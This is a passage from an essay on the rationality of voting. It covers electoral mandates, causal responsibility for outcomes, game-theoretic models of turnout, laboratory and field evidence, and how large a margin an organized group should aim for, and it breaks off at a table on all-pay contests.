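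Fowler's explanation is that parties learn from election results where voters stand. After a landslide, the winning party realizes it could have run a more extreme candidate, and the losing party realizes it needs a more moderate one. He also tested whether the pattern could be due to chance, since extreme candidates tend to lose badly and the next candidate is likely to be less extreme anyway. If it were, elections four years earlier should have shown the same pattern, but it did not appear across 384 such cases.

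However, the vote share explained only about 2% of the variation in how candidates' ideology changed. A landslide usually reflects public opinion, so parties could have been responding to opinion they saw in polls rather than to the margin. The value of an extra vote depends on what happens when the margin changes and opinion does not, as when rain keeps some supporters at home. Fowler's controls for state, year and presidential vote make it less likely that opinion explains the whole pattern, but they can't rule out that possibility.

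In *Mandates, parties, and voters*, Fowler and Smirnov used experiments and simulations as well as election data, and also found that both parties move toward the winner's position. In *Mandate and paternalism*, Faravelli, Man and Walsh (2015) cite evidence that US Representatives who win by larger margins vote in a more partisan way, although a strongly partisan district could produce both the margin and the voting record. Herrera and colleagues mention research in which presidents pursued more major policy changes after bigger wins, and bond investors expected larger changes after landslides.

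More recent work is less favorable. Matsusaka (2025) used referendum results to measure constituents' opinions of 33 laws in 10 states, then compared them with 4,192 votes by their legislators. The legislators agreed with the majority in their district 66% of the time, and their own ideology explained their votes better than their constituents' opinions did. If a narrow win made legislators follow their constituents more closely, agreement should have been higher in competitive districts, but Matsusaka found no reliable link. This is evidence against one way that margins might affect policy, though they could still affect a party's bargaining power or its choice of candidates.

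A modest win does not necessarily restrain the winner. In *Did Donald Trump Receive a Mandate for Sweeping Change in 2024?* (2025), the political scientist George C. Edwards finds that Trump's victory was modest by historical standards and that the public did not see it as a mandate for sweeping change. Trump claimed a historic mandate anyway and began making drastic changes as soon as he took office.

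### What an extra vote of margin is worth

Suppose a unanimous win for the better candidate would do S more good for society than the narrowest possible win, and that this benefit is spread evenly over N possible votes of margin. Each vote is then worth S/N. In an uncertain race, the chance that a vote is pivotal is also inversely proportional to the size of the electorate, so the expected benefit of possibly deciding the election is of the same order. But a vote is certain to produce the small benefit of a wider margin and unlikely to produce the large benefit of deciding the election.

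The table compares them in a district with 100,000 other voters, where the better candidate's victory is worth $100 million and the forecast has a standard error of 3 points. It assumes that S is $10 million.

| Forecast for the better candidate | Value of the chance of a pivotal vote | Value of the extra margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $6,600 | $100 |
| 55% | $1,700 | $100 |
| 60% | $26 | $100 |
| 65% | 2.5 cents | $100 |

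The margin hardly affects the decision to vote in a close race, but it accounts for nearly all of a vote's value in a safe seat. There, S needs to be only $1 million, or 1% of what is at stake in the election, to justify a $10 trip to the polls. But the $10 million figure is invented. The studies of Congress do not put a dollar value on margins, and if politicians were really responding to opinion rather than to margins, S could be close to zero.

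Herrera and colleagues conclude that in large elections the margin matters far more than the chance of a pivotal vote, because that chance falls exponentially as the electorate grows. Meirowitz and Shotts (2007), in *Pivots Versus Signals in Elections*, reach a similar conclusion about votes that signal voters' preferences to future candidates. Both models treat votes as independent draws from a known distribution, the assumption that produced Jason Brennan's tiny figure. If the expected vote share is uncertain, both effects shrink at the same rate as each other when the electorate grows. The table would then be the same for a district of any size, as long as the stakes per person didn't change.

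The size of a win gives a selfish voter little reason to vote. If a unanimous win would be worth $1,000 more to her than a narrow one, her vote would gain her a cent. The model by Faravelli and colleagues predicts that some people will keep voting however large the electorate becomes, but only if voters are "paternalistic", meaning they care how policy affects others.

### Politicians who respond in steps

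An extra vote can have value on average even though no representative will notice a single vote. Suppose a representative changes course whenever her margin passes another multiple of 5,000 votes, and each change is worth $500,000. An extra vote then has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a change, so it is worth $100 on average. The same reasoning applies to recounts.

This works only if the voter can't tell where the result will fall between two steps. Suppose instead that the only step is at a ten-point lead, where newspapers start to call the result a mandate. Such a step is realistic, since *Voting as communicating* (2016) cites a study in which voting in Congress shifted after elections that the news media had labeled mandates. If the candidate is forecast to win by 30 points, an extra vote is worth less than $3 even if the whole $10 million depends on that label. And if a representative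 ignores vote totals and follows polls or her own convictions, the extra vote is worth nothing.

### Sure winners and sure losers

If policy follows the vote share, a vote for a sure loser has more effect than a vote for a sure winner. At 65% to 35%, an extra vote for the leader moves the share about half as far as an extra vote for the trailing candidate does. With the same $10 million at stake, a vote for the better candidate is worth about $70 if she is ahead and about $130 if she is behind. The trailing candidate's supporters can weaken the winner's mandate and, if Fowler is right, pull both parties' next candidates in their direction.

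Guerrero's argument gives those supporters no reason to vote, because he measures the winner's support by the percentage of all adults who voted for her, and a vote for her rival does not reduce it. Kevin Elliott argues that politicians may neglect or misunderstand the interests of groups that don't vote, which applies to both sides. Saunders (2025) criticizes this argument in *Voting, Representation, and Institutions*.

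A moderate who slightly prefers a sure winner might not want a landslide, because it could encourage the winner's party to run someone more extreme next time. In an example from Meirowitz and Shotts, three voters choose between candidates at 0.5 and 1 on a policy scale from 0 to 1, and their votes also influence the next election's platforms. A voter whose ideal policy is 0.7 is closer to the first candidate, but in equilibrium she votes for the second to pull later policy to the right. People who care about margins can therefore have a reason to want their preferred candidate to win narrowly, and that reason is absent from the pivotal-vote calculation.

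### Helping to cause the win

The philosopher Alvin Goldman defends surplus votes without assuming that they change policy. In *Why Citizens Should Vote* (1999), he mainly looks for moral reasons to vote. As *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015) explains his view, each vote for the winner contributes to the victory, even if the winner has more votes than needed, and each vote for the loser counteracts it. On this view, people are morally responsible for results they help cause in this way, so they earn credit for supporting a good party and opposing a bad one.

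A commentary from KCUR (2013), a public radio station in Kansas City, compares this to an execution in which three soldiers fire at once. The victim would still have died if any one of them had held fire, but that does not clear the three of responsibility. Nick (2021), in *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?*, draws on the legal scholar Richard Wright, who counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that is enough to produce the result. If a candidate needs six votes and gets eight, she could have won without any particular one of them, but each vote is a necessary part of some group of six that would have been just enough.

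Brennan (2011) writes in *Causal Responsibility and Voting* that Richard Tuck endorsed Goldman's argument, with minor changes, in *Free Riding* (2008). Tuck's version focuses on the votes that actually elect the candidate. Suppose officials count the ballots one at a time and a candidate needs 51 votes. The first 51 for her elect her, and any others are surplus. If she gets 60, each of her voters has an 85% chance of being among those 51, so someone who wants to help bring about the win has a good chance of doing so. If she gets 90, the chance is 57%.

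The main objection is that this recommends making sacrifices for a result that is already assured. Parfit described a case in which four people are needed to rescue a hundred trapped miners. One of the four could instead save ten other people on her own, because a volunteer would take her place. If she joins the rescue anyway, her equal share of the credit is 25 lives, but the ten other people die. *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* accepts that surplus votes contribute to a win but doubts that this matters morally.

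Goldman's defenders can reply that responsibility is only one reason among others, and that saving ten lives easily outweighs it. *A New Solution to the Rational Voter Paradox* (Mladenović and Vasić, 2024) still uses his account to explain why voting can be rational. But the objection also applies when the cost is only $10. If a candidate is certain to win and her margin has no effect on policy, another vote for her makes nobody better off, so the voter has to value having taken part. Tuck's account gives no such reason to someone who supports a sure loser, because her vote can't be among the votes that elect a candidate. Goldman would give her credit for opposing the winner, even though the winner still takes office.

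## What happens when every voter calculates

So far, each voter has estimated the chance of a pivotal vote from polls or past elections, treating the other votes as given. But the other voters may be making the same calculation, and their conclusions affect the chance she is estimating. In the earlier example, 100 supporters of A each put the chance of a pivotal vote at 1 in 20. All of them voted, and A won by 60 votes. If they had foreseen that result, each would have known that her own vote made no difference and stayed home, and B would have won. Either forecast becomes false once everyone acts on it. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no voter would do better by changing only her own.

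### An argument that undermines itself

Bertram (2004), in *Rational voting*, points out that the skeptic's vote is unlikely to be pivotal only because so many other people vote, and the skeptic's argument for staying home applies to them too. If they all stayed home, anyone who voted anyway could choose the government alone, and that vote would be worth far more than the trip. But everyone else would then have the same reason to vote, and if they all did, each vote would again be nearly worthless.

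A reader of Bertram's post replied that the skeptic needs to know only how many people vote, not why. If 100 million people turn out from habit or duty, one more vote is unlikely to matter, even if those people are irrational. Bertram accepted this as advice to one person. But he objected to theorists who also explain politics by assuming that everybody is rational, because they can't take high turnout for granted while arguing that no rational person votes.

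Palfrey and Rosenthal (1983) write in *A strategic calculus of voting* that models which assume everyone votes and then imply that nobody should contain a logical fallacy rather than a paradox. They note that Downs recognized this problem in 1957 but appealed to citizens' sense of duty to get around it.

Everyone abstaining is not an equilibrium if a coin toss settles ties and the burden of voting is less than half the benefit of winning, because anyone could gain by casting the only vote. In a large electorate, everyone voting is usually not an equilibrium either. In equilibrium, then, some people vote while others stay home, even if they are alike in every relevant way.

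### Three voters

For example, in a very small election, candidate A has two supporters and candidate B has one. A win is worth $100 to each supporter of the winning candidate, voting costs $32, and a coin toss settles ties. A vote that makes or breaks a tie is therefore worth $50.

No set of definite plans is stable. If all three vote, A wins 2–1 and B's supporter has spent $32 without changing the result, so he should stay home. A then needs only one vote, so one of A's supporters can stay home too. But then B's supporter can force a tie by voting, and if he does, A's second supporter should vote to break it, which means all three are voting again.

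The solution is a mixed strategy, in which a person votes with a certain probability. People are willing to leave the choice to chance only if voting and staying home are equally good for them. Here, the $50 gain multiplied by the chance that a vote is pivotal must equal the $32 cost of voting, so that chance must be 0.64.

Let q be the probability that each of A's supporters votes, and r the probability that B's supporter does. B's supporter is pivotal unless both of A's supporters vote, so

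1 − q² = 0.64

which gives q = 0.6. One of A's supporters is pivotal unless the other one votes and B's supporter stays home, so

1 − q × (1 − r) = 0.64

With q at 0.6, r must be 0.4. The table shows how the election can then turn out.

| Votes for A | Votes for B | Probability | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 0.360 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.288 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.192 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 1/2 |
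| 0 | 1 | 0.064 | 0 |

A wins 79.2% of the time, although A would always win if all three voted.

This is the only equilibrium in which A's supporters act alike. In two other equilibria, one of A's supporters always votes, the other votes 36% of the time, and B's supporter votes 64% of the time. A's chance of winning is almost the same, just under 80%.

A person's decision whether to vote can look random to others even if he doesn't make it by chance. Suppose each person's cost of voting is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50, and only that person knows it. In equilibrium, A's supporters vote if their own cost is below about $34, and B's supporter votes if his is below about $27. To the others, each of A's supporters appears to vote with a probability of 68%, and B's supporter with a probability of 53%. A wins 81% of the time.

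### Free riding on the larger side

In the mixed equilibrium, each of A's two supporters can expect $60, which is $79.20 from the chance of winning minus an average of $19.20 in voting costs. If both were sure to vote, A would always win and each would do better, getting $68. But if one of them is sure to vote and B's supporter has given up, the other can save $32 by staying home. Economists call this free riding, because she benefits from the win and leaves the cost of voting to someone else, which B's supporter can't do because B has no other supporters.

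However, free riding raises the three people's combined expected gain to $128 in equilibrium, compared with $104 if all three vote. Palfrey and Rosenthal find the same pattern more generally. It arises because votes on opposite sides cancel out, which wastes the cost of casting them. The drawback is that the smaller side sometimes wins.

How often it wins depends on the cost of voting. For any cost below $50, the equilibrium in which A's supporters act alike has r equal to 1 − q.

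| Cost of voting | Each A supporter votes | B's supporter votes | Average lead for A | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18 | 80% | 20% | 1.4 votes | 94% |
| $32 | 60% | 40% | 0.8 votes | 79% |
| $42 | 40% | 60% | 0.2 votes | 57% |
| $48 | 20% | 80% | −0.4 votes | 30% |

With full turnout, A would lead by one vote. When voting costs $32, A's average lead is a little smaller, and at $42 the race is nearly even. But the larger side doesn't always vote at a lower rate. At $18, B's supporter votes so rarely that A's average lead is more than one vote.

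B's supporter also votes more often as the cost of voting rises. Voters who randomize between voting and abstaining must be indifferent between the two, so a higher cost requires a higher chance of being pivotal. That chance rises for A's supporters when B's supporter votes more often, and for him when they vote less often.

With more people on a side, free riding can be extreme. Palfrey and Rosenthal consider a large group of supporters with no opposition. If the burden of voting is a millionth of the value of winning and everyone votes with the same probability, the expected number of voters is about 13, however large the group is. The supporters still almost always win, since the chance that nobody votes is about 2 in a million.

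In a large electorate with supporters on both sides, those on the smaller side usually have a stronger incentive to vote. Suppose everyone knows that each vote cast has a 60% chance of being for A. Then A is 1.5 times as likely to be one vote ahead as one vote behind. An extra vote for B would create a tie in the first case, and an extra vote for A would in the second, so B's supporters are more likely to be pivotal. If voting is equally burdensome for everyone and everyone has the same stake in the result, B's supporters must vote at a higher rate than A's, high enough to make the expected vote totals equal. This underdog effect makes elections closer than the electorate's preferences would suggest.

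### Why predicted turnout collapses

Equilibrium explains why some people vote, but not why so many do. Owen and Grofman (1984), in *To vote or not to vote*, calculate how many people can vote before the next vote is no longer worth its cost. They use the binomial model and assume that supporters of both candidates vote at the same rate. The table gives solutions to their equation when voting costs one-thousandth of the value of winning, such as $10 when winning is worth $10,000. The last column is calculated for 100 million eligible voters.

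| Leader's expected share of the vote | Number who vote | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 637,000 | 0.6% |
| 50.1% | 242,000 | 0.2% |
| 51% | 10,300 | 0.01% |
| 60% | 195 | 0.0002% |

(Owen and Grofman print 380,000 for a share of 50.1%, but that figure does not satisfy their equation.) The number of voters does not depend on how many people are eligible, so turnout as a share of the electorate falls toward zero as the electorate grows. The table's figures are also on the high side, because they count a pivotal vote as worth the full value of winning. At half that value, the first figure falls to 159,000.

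If the underdog effect increases the smaller side's turnout rate enough to make an uneven race even, the number of voters rises only to about the figure in the first row, which is still less than 1% of the electorate.

Palfrey and Rosenthal did find equilibria with high turnout in large electorates, in which a fixed set of people on one side is certain to vote and the other side almost matches their number. Turnout then approaches twice the minority's share of the electorate, or 80% if the split is 60 to 40. But these equilibria require people to know very exactly who will vote. Two years later, in *Voter Participation and Strategic Uncertainty*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1985) showed that if people are unsure of one another's preferences and voting costs, the only people who vote in a large electorate are those who enjoy voting or whose costs are practically zero.

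The economist John Ledyard had already studied voters who know their own preferences but only the distribution of other people's. According to *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout* (Kaplow and Kominers, 2020), his 1984 model also predicts a tiny turnout, but one that reflects how much people care. Suppose 60% of the electorate prefers A, while the 40% who prefer B care twice as much. If voting costs are spread evenly near zero, B's supporters are twice as likely to vote, so B wins with 80 votes for every 60 that A gets. B's victory also produces the greater total benefit. In one version of the model, the candidates compete by moving toward the policy that maximizes this total, and once they offer the same policy, nobody has a reason to vote.

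### Uncertain popularity and a little altruism

The collapse depends partly on the assumption that everyone knows how likely a random voter is to support each candidate. Brennan's tiny figure rests on the same assumption, which Myatt (2015) drops in *A Theory of Voter Turnout*. In his model, people have a forecast of the candidates' popularity that may be wrong, and each person decides whether to vote knowing that everyone else is deciding the same way.

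The underdog effect persists for a different reason. An underdog supporter can take her own preference as slight evidence that the underdog is more popular than expected. If the leader's expected support is 60% and both sides vote at the same rate, a tie requires the leader's true support to be 50%. The underdog's supporters consider this 1.5 times as likely as the leader's supporters do, so they vote at a higher rate. When everyone has the same cost of voting and the same stake in the outcome, the two sides are equally willing to vote only if the leader's expected advantage has disappeared.

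Let s be the leader's expected share of support, f the probability density of her true share at s, B the value of winning to each voter, c the cost of voting and n the number of eligible voters. As long as some people on both sides stay home, the expected turnout is about

2 × s × (1 − s) × f × B/(c × n)

Myatt's main example is a city of 100,000 people, 75,000 of them eligible to vote. A poll puts the leader's support at about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval five points wide, which makes f about 31. If people will vote when they have at least a 1 in 2,500 chance of changing the winner, so that B/c is 2,500, turnout is about 50%. About 42% of the leader's supporters and 63% of the underdog's vote, so each candidate can expect around 18,750 votes, and the leader wins only if their support is higher than the poll estimate.

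Even with a 1 in 2,500 chance of deciding the election, a selfish voter would need $25,000 at stake to justify a voting cost of $10. If each voter stood to gain only a $1,000 tax cut, predicted turnout would be 2%.

Myatt's model predicts high turnout in larger electorates if voters are slightly altruistic. In a region of 5 million people with a similar poll, 50% turnout requires people to vote for a 1 in 125,000 chance of changing the result. If voting costs each of them $5, they must value that change at $625,000. Suppose a voter thinks the better candidate would be worth $250 a year to every inhabitant for five years, or $6.25 billion in total. She then needs to care about a stranger's dollar only one ten-thousandth as much as her own. As in the model by Edlin and colleagues, the same degree of concern is enough in a country of 100 million. Evren (2012) independently reached a similar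 result in *Altruism and Voting*, using a model in which the number of altruistic voters is uncertain.

This answers the claim that high turnout is impossible for people who care about results. It is weaker as an explanation of actual turnout, because the prediction is so sensitive to a quantity nobody can measure precisely. If concern for strangers rises from one ten-thousandth to one-thousandth, Myatt's equations predict that all the underdog's supporters will vote, along with about 74% of the leader's. Total turnout is then about 84%, and the leader wins about 97% of the time, because the underdog's side can no longer offset its smaller size with higher turnout once all its members are voting.

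The exact balance between the candidates also depends on everyone having the same voting cost. If costs are spread evenly upward from zero, a leader with 60% support can expect about 55% of the vote. The underdog's side can raise its turnout only by drawing in supporters with higher costs, which limits how far it can catch up. With a very precise poll, voters can then practically rule out a tie, and turnout falls back toward zero.

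Myatt disputes the claim that voluntary voting elects the candidate who produces the greater total benefit. That result depends on voting costs being spread evenly near zero, as in Ledyard's model. If very low costs are rarer than moderate ones, the underdog effect can be strong enough to elect the candidate who produces less benefit.

### Voters who use rules of thumb

Few voters could solve any of these equations, so Meir and Ghalme (2026), in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, let people estimate their influence by almost any rule that depends on the expected number of voters and margin. People vote if the cost of voting, divided by the value of winning, is less than their estimated influence.

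Turnout depends most on how people react to an expected tie. If they think their influence disappears in a big enough electorate even when the race is even, only those who would vote anyway turn out. Suppose instead that people always feel they count when they expect a tie, but see any fixed lead as decisive once the electorate is large enough. High turnout is then possible, but only in a nearly tied election.

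For example, suppose 60% of the electorate prefers A, and their costs of voting are spread evenly from zero to the full value of winning. The other 40% prefer B. Half of them vote whatever happens, and the rest have costs spread like those of A's supporters. If everyone with a cost below half the value of winning votes, each candidate gets votes from 30% of the electorate. Turnout is 60% and the race is even, so people feel their votes matter enough to keep voting.

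There is a stable equilibrium just above this point, where A is slightly ahead. If a few more people vote, most of them support A, so the lead widens, people feel less influential, and some drop out again. Just below the point, B is ahead, and each person who drops out widens B's lead and discourages others, until only B's committed supporters are left. The same electorate can therefore produce a high turnout with a narrow win for the majority's candidate, or a low turnout with a win for the minority's.

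Even in the stable equilibrium, A may lose. Random variation in who supports whom changes the vote shares by an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. As the electorate grows, A's chance of winning approaches 100% if A's expected lead shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, and 50% if it shrinks faster. If the lead shrinks at the same rate, A's chance settles somewhere in between. In one of Meir and Ghalme's examples, it is about 95% however many people vote.

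Altruism, like a rule of thumb, can sustain turnout. Under the binomial model, the chance of a tie in an evenly balanced race falls in proportion to 1/√n, so altruistic voters who estimate that chance correctly can still have reason to vote if their stakes grow at least as fast as √n. But the chance falls exponentially in an uneven race, so the election still has to be nearly tied unless there is uncertainty about the candidates' popularity.

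### Tests in the laboratory and the field

Laboratory elections give these models their best support, because experimenters can set the stakes, the costs and the number of people on each side. Levine and Palfrey (2007), in *The Paradox of Voter Participation?*, tested a version in which players do not know one another's costs. As the theory predicts, turnout was lower in larger electorates, higher when the sides were close in size, and higher among supporters of the less popular alternative. But in the larger electorates, more people voted than the theory predicted.

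Kuo and Wang (2013), in *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*, repeated the nine-player version and asked participants to state the highest cost at which they would vote. Close races and underdog status again raised turnout. Turnout was significantly higher than predicted, and random errors in the players' choices explained only part of the excess. People also adjusted the highest cost they would accept after rounds in which a vote had been pivotal. Small, repeated laboratory elections produce many such rounds, whereas someone who votes in national elections will probably never experience one.

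The underdog effect sometimes cancels only part of the larger side's advantage, as Herrera, Morelli and Palfrey (2014) found in their experiment and as happens in Myatt's model when costs vary. They also compared winner-take-all elections with proportional power sharing. The results broadly supported their prediction that winner-take-all attracts more voters than power sharing when the sides are evenly matched and fewer when there is a clear underdog.

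Evidence from real elections is harder to interpret. Palfrey and Rosenthal cite studies in which turnout rose with the closeness of French legislative races and varied strongly with community size in more than 2,000 Oregon school referendums. But Kaplow and Kominers point out that close races also attract more publicity, campaign spending and efforts to get people to the polls. They add that in 2008 the chance of casting a decisive vote for president was over 100 times higher in some states than in others, though turnout differed far less. Where one party dominates, its primary usually decides who takes office, yet fewer people vote in it than in the general election.

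Experiments can separate the effect of believing a race is close from the effect of the campaign itself. In the 2010 elections for US state governors, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, asked voters how close they expected the race to be, showed them a poll that either did or did not suggest a close race, and asked again. Voters' beliefs moved toward the poll they saw, but their turnout did not change. A much larger experiment in the 2014 elections also found little relationship between the polls people saw and whether they voted.

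Participants greatly overestimated the chance of a very close result. This fits the idea that people rely on rules of thumb, but it also makes the lack of an effect on turnout harder to reconcile with Meir and Ghalme's model. If people think a vote has a real chance of deciding the election, some of them should stay home when they learn that the race is lopsided. Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of their evidence depends on how much the polls changed people's beliefs.

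Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*. They criticize earlier experiments for comparing a message about a close race with a message on another theme, since one may simply be more persuasive. The disagreement is about whether closeness moves some people to vote, not whether it explains why most voters turn out.

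Kaplow and Kominers conclude that most people vote for reasons unrelated to being pivotal, and their own model sets the chance of a pivotal vote to zero. That may be close enough for predicting turnout, but it does not mean a public-spirited person should ignore the chance when deciding whether to vote. Habitual voters even keep her calculation valid when others make the same one, because they will turn out whatever the calculating minority decides.

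## Whether a group should aim for a bare majority

Voters who decide separately whether to vote tend to rely on one another to do it. A group that could decide together how many of its members will vote would avoid that problem, but it would have to choose that number. If extra votes add nothing to a win, a bare majority wins with the least effort. The pivotal-vote calculation therefore seems to imply that every well-organized group should aim to win by as little as possible.

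### The case against spare votes

In the earlier example of an organizer with 100 supporters, sending all of them instead of the necessary 41 would have wasted $590.

Riker had made a similar argument about political alliances in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), six years before his article with Ordeshook. Suppose five legislators can divide $60,000 among themselves by majority vote. If three form a coalition and split the money equally, each gets $20,000. Adding a fourth would cut each share to $15,000 without winning any more money. Riker generalized this as the size principle, which holds that only minimum winning coalitions will form if one side gains what the other loses, members can pay one another for support, and everyone is rational and has perfect information.

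Political scientists disputed whether this follows even in theory. In *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions*, Robert Butterworth gave counterexamples and concluded that the principle is unsound in general. In *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, Shepsle (1974) replied that Butterworth had omitted something, and that the principle does well when combined with a reasonable theory of how such games are settled.

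Riker also limited the strict version to cases of perfect information. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle* quotes him as saying that in ordinary politics people form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning". A leader who suspects that a partner will defect should therefore recruit more than the minimum. A group should seek more spare members for an election than for a coalition, because an extra voter takes no share of the winnings and the only added effort is her trip to the polls.

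### Harsanyi's thousand supporters

The economist John Harsanyi applied similar reasoning to voting in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). In his example, 1,000 people favor an important measure and can be fairly sure that 800 others will vote against it. He compared two kinds of utilitarian, both of whom want to maximize everyone's welfare.

An act utilitarian chooses her own act while taking other people's choices as given. Her vote matters only if exactly 800 other supporters vote. Harsanyi thought this so unlikely that most act utilitarians would stay home and the measure would fail. A rule utilitarian follows the rule that would have the best results if all rule utilitarians followed it. The measure passes if all 1,000 supporters vote and fails if none do, so they all vote.

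That is 199 more than they need. But Harsanyi says they will all vote "if mixed strategies are not permitted", so the rule has to send either everyone or no one to the polls. According to Coate and Conlin's *Voter Turnout* (2002), Harsanyi's 1980 article on rule utilitarianism drops this restriction. In that article, each citizen votes with the probability that would be best if everyone used it, which is less than one because surplus votes would waste people's time.

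Even so, the best probability of voting produces more than a bare majority on average. If each of the 1,000 supporters voted with a probability of 80.1%, they would cast an average of 801 votes, exactly the number they need, and the measure would fail almost half the time. Suppose that passing it is worth $1 million to society and each vote costs $10 worth of time. The best probability is then about 85%, which gives an average of 848 votes. The measure fails only about once in 40,000 times, and the supporters save about $1,500 worth of time compared with everyone voting.

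### A plan for exactly 51 votes

An organizer who can tell particular people to vote doesn't need to rely on chance. Suppose A has 600 supporters. For each of them, a win is worth $1,000 and voting takes $10 worth of time and trouble. B's supporters have already cast exactly 50 votes by mail, and a tie elects B.

If exactly 51 of A's supporters plan to vote, the plan is an equilibrium. A would lose if any of the 51 stayed home, so each gains $1,000 by spending $10, and the other 549 have no reason to join them. It is also an equilibrium if nobody plans to vote, since one vote against 50 achieves nothing. No other number is an equilibrium. With 30 voters A loses and with 70 A wins, but in both cases any one of them could save $10 by staying home without changing the result.

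The bare majority therefore depends on everyone knowing who is on the list. If the 600 can't agree on names and must all vote with the same probability, the best probability for the group is about 13.7%. On average 82 people then vote, about 30 more than with a list.

Even with a list, the plan can easily fail. Suppose each person on it has a 2% chance of not arriving, because of illness, a flat tire or a forgotten date. The chance that all 51 arrive is 0.98^51, or about 36%. The table shows what happens when the organizer sends more people. The last column is the increase in the chance of winning from the last person added, multiplied by the $600,000 that a win is worth to the whole group.

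| Supporters sent | Chance of losing | Expected gain from the last person added |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 64% | $214,000 |
| 52 | 28% | $218,000 |
| 53 | 9% | $114,000 |
| 55 | 1 in 200 | $10,800 |
| 57 | 1 in 7,100 | $445 |
| 59 | 1 in 380,000 | $10.50 |
| 60 | 1 in 3.2 million | $1.40 |

The last person worth sending is the fifty-ninth, who is only just worth the cost. The eight spare voters cost the group $80 and turn a probable loss into a nearly certain win.

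Supporters who cared only about their own $1,000 would settle on a shorter list. With 55 people on it, each has about a 1.8% chance of being pivotal, worth an expected $18, while a fifty-sixth would expect to gain only $4. Even for them, a list of 51 is no longer stable, because anyone left off it would have a 37% chance of deciding the election by voting. Once people may fail to arrive, a bare majority is neither the best plan for the group nor an equilibrium among its members.

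The table also assumes that absences are independent, which makes a group of 59 look safer than it is. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a storm that gives each person on the list a 20% chance of staying home. A group of 59 would probably lose in the storm. With $600,000 at stake, it is worth paying for more protection, and the best group size rises to 76.

Requiring every supporter to vote is even riskier, because no other vote can replace a missing one. In an example from Harsanyi's 1980 article, a measure passes only if all 1,000 people who favor it vote. He argued that act utilitarians would probably fail to pass it, because each would vote only if reasonably sure that the other 999 would. Schwarz (2014), in *Consequentialism and voting*, calculated that if voting lowers welfare by 1 unit and passing the measure raises it by 2,000, each should vote when there is at least a 1 in 2,000 chance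 that all the others will.

Schwarz adds that if at least one absence is more likely than not, everyone does better on average if they all stay home than if they all try to vote. Even a 0.1% chance of each person failing to arrive is enough, since all 1,000 then arrive just 37% of the time. A commenter on the post found an even worse possibility, a mixed equilibrium in which each person votes with a probability of about 99.2%. Nearly everyone then goes to the polls, but the measure passes only about once in 2,000 times.

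### How large a lead to aim for

In most elections the larger uncertainty is about the other side. Let T be the number of voters a group sends, B the value of a win to the whole group, and c the cost of each vote. If ties lose, the group wins when the opposing total is below T, so its expected gain is

B × P(opposing total < T) − c × T

Sending one more person changes the result only if the opponents have exactly T votes, since T would tie and lose while T + 1 would win. The extra person is therefore worth sending as long as

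B × P(opposing total = T) > c

The best target is the point at which the two sides of this condition become equal. If the forecast of the opposing total follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, that point is above the expected total by

s × √(2 × ln(B ÷ (c × s × √(2π))))

For example, suppose a group expects its opponents to cast 50,000 votes, with a standard deviation of 1,000. A win is worth $10 million to the group, and each vote costs it $10. The group should add voters until the last one has a one-in-a-million chance of being pivotal, because that chance of winning $10 million is worth $10. The bell curve for the opponents' turnout falls to that level about 3.46 standard deviations above its center, so the group should send about 53,460 voters and aim for a lead of 3,460.

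The target depends mainly on how well the group can predict its opponents' turnout.

| Standard deviation of the opposing total | Best lead to aim for | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None |
| 100 | 407 | 1 in 43,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,460 | 1 in 3,700 |
| 3,000 | 9,380 | 1 in 1,130 |
| 5,000 | 14,800 | 1 in 650 |

Only the first row shows a bare majority. With a better forecast, the best lead to aim for is smaller and the win is more secure, because a given level of safety takes fewer extra votes.

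With a standard deviation of 1,000, the condition is also met at about 46,540 votes, on the rising side of the bell curve, where the last voter is also worth exactly $10. Stopping there would be a particularly bad choice, because each additional voter would be worth more than the one before. The group also has to check that the whole effort is worthwhile. Sending 53,460 people costs about $535,000, so if a win were worth only $500,000, the group would do better to send nobody.

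An organizer deciding whether to turn out one more voter faces the same pivotal-vote calculation as a public-spirited supporter deciding whether to be that voter, and would get the same answer. The calculation leads to a bare majority only if the opposing total is certain, because another vote then has no chance of being pivotal once the group has enough votes to win.

However, the value of a win has to include the benefit to everyone in the group. If the $10 million consists of $100 for each of 100,000 supporters, a supporter who counts only her own share can expect to gain at most 4 cents from voting, even when the forecast makes a tie as likely as it can be. A group of such people would not win narrowly, because none of them would vote.

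In a national election, the best lead may be larger than the group can achieve. Suppose a party expects its opponent to get 60 million votes, give or take 2 million. If a win is worth $33 billion and each vote costs $10, the party should keep sending voters until its expected lead is about 7.2 million votes, or more than 5 percentage points. If it doesn't have enough supporters to reach that lead, they should all vote. If a larger win would also lead to better policies, the target would be higher.

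### When the other side responds

A group's opponents may also change their turnout when they learn its target. Suppose A has 600 supporters and B has 100, each vote costs $10, and a tie goes to A, the larger side. If B learns that A will send 51 people, it can win by sending 52. A can then win the tie by also sending 52, B can send 53, and so on. Once A sends 100, B can't win and should send nobody. But A could then save its $1,000 by staying home too, which would let B win with a single vote.

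If winning is worth enough to each side, no pair of definite plans is stable. Economists call such a contest an all-pay auction, because the highest bidder wins but every bidder pays. Levine and Mattozzi's *Voter Turnout with Peer Punishment* (2020) models elections this way, with each party's turnout as its bid. In the paper's equilibrium, neither party has a predictable target, except where both send only the committed supporters who would vote anyway. Levine told the American Economic Association that turnout is uncertain for reasons "intrinsic to the nature of voting".

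The contest between 600 and 100 supporters is a simplified case in which nobody is committed and persuading people to vote costs nothing. In equilibrium, A either sends 100 people or picks a lower number at random, while B either sends nobody or picks a number up to 100. The table shows the equilibrium when both sides value the prize equally.

| Value of winning to each side | A sends 100 | B sends nobody | A wins | Average lead for A |
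|---|---|---|---|---|
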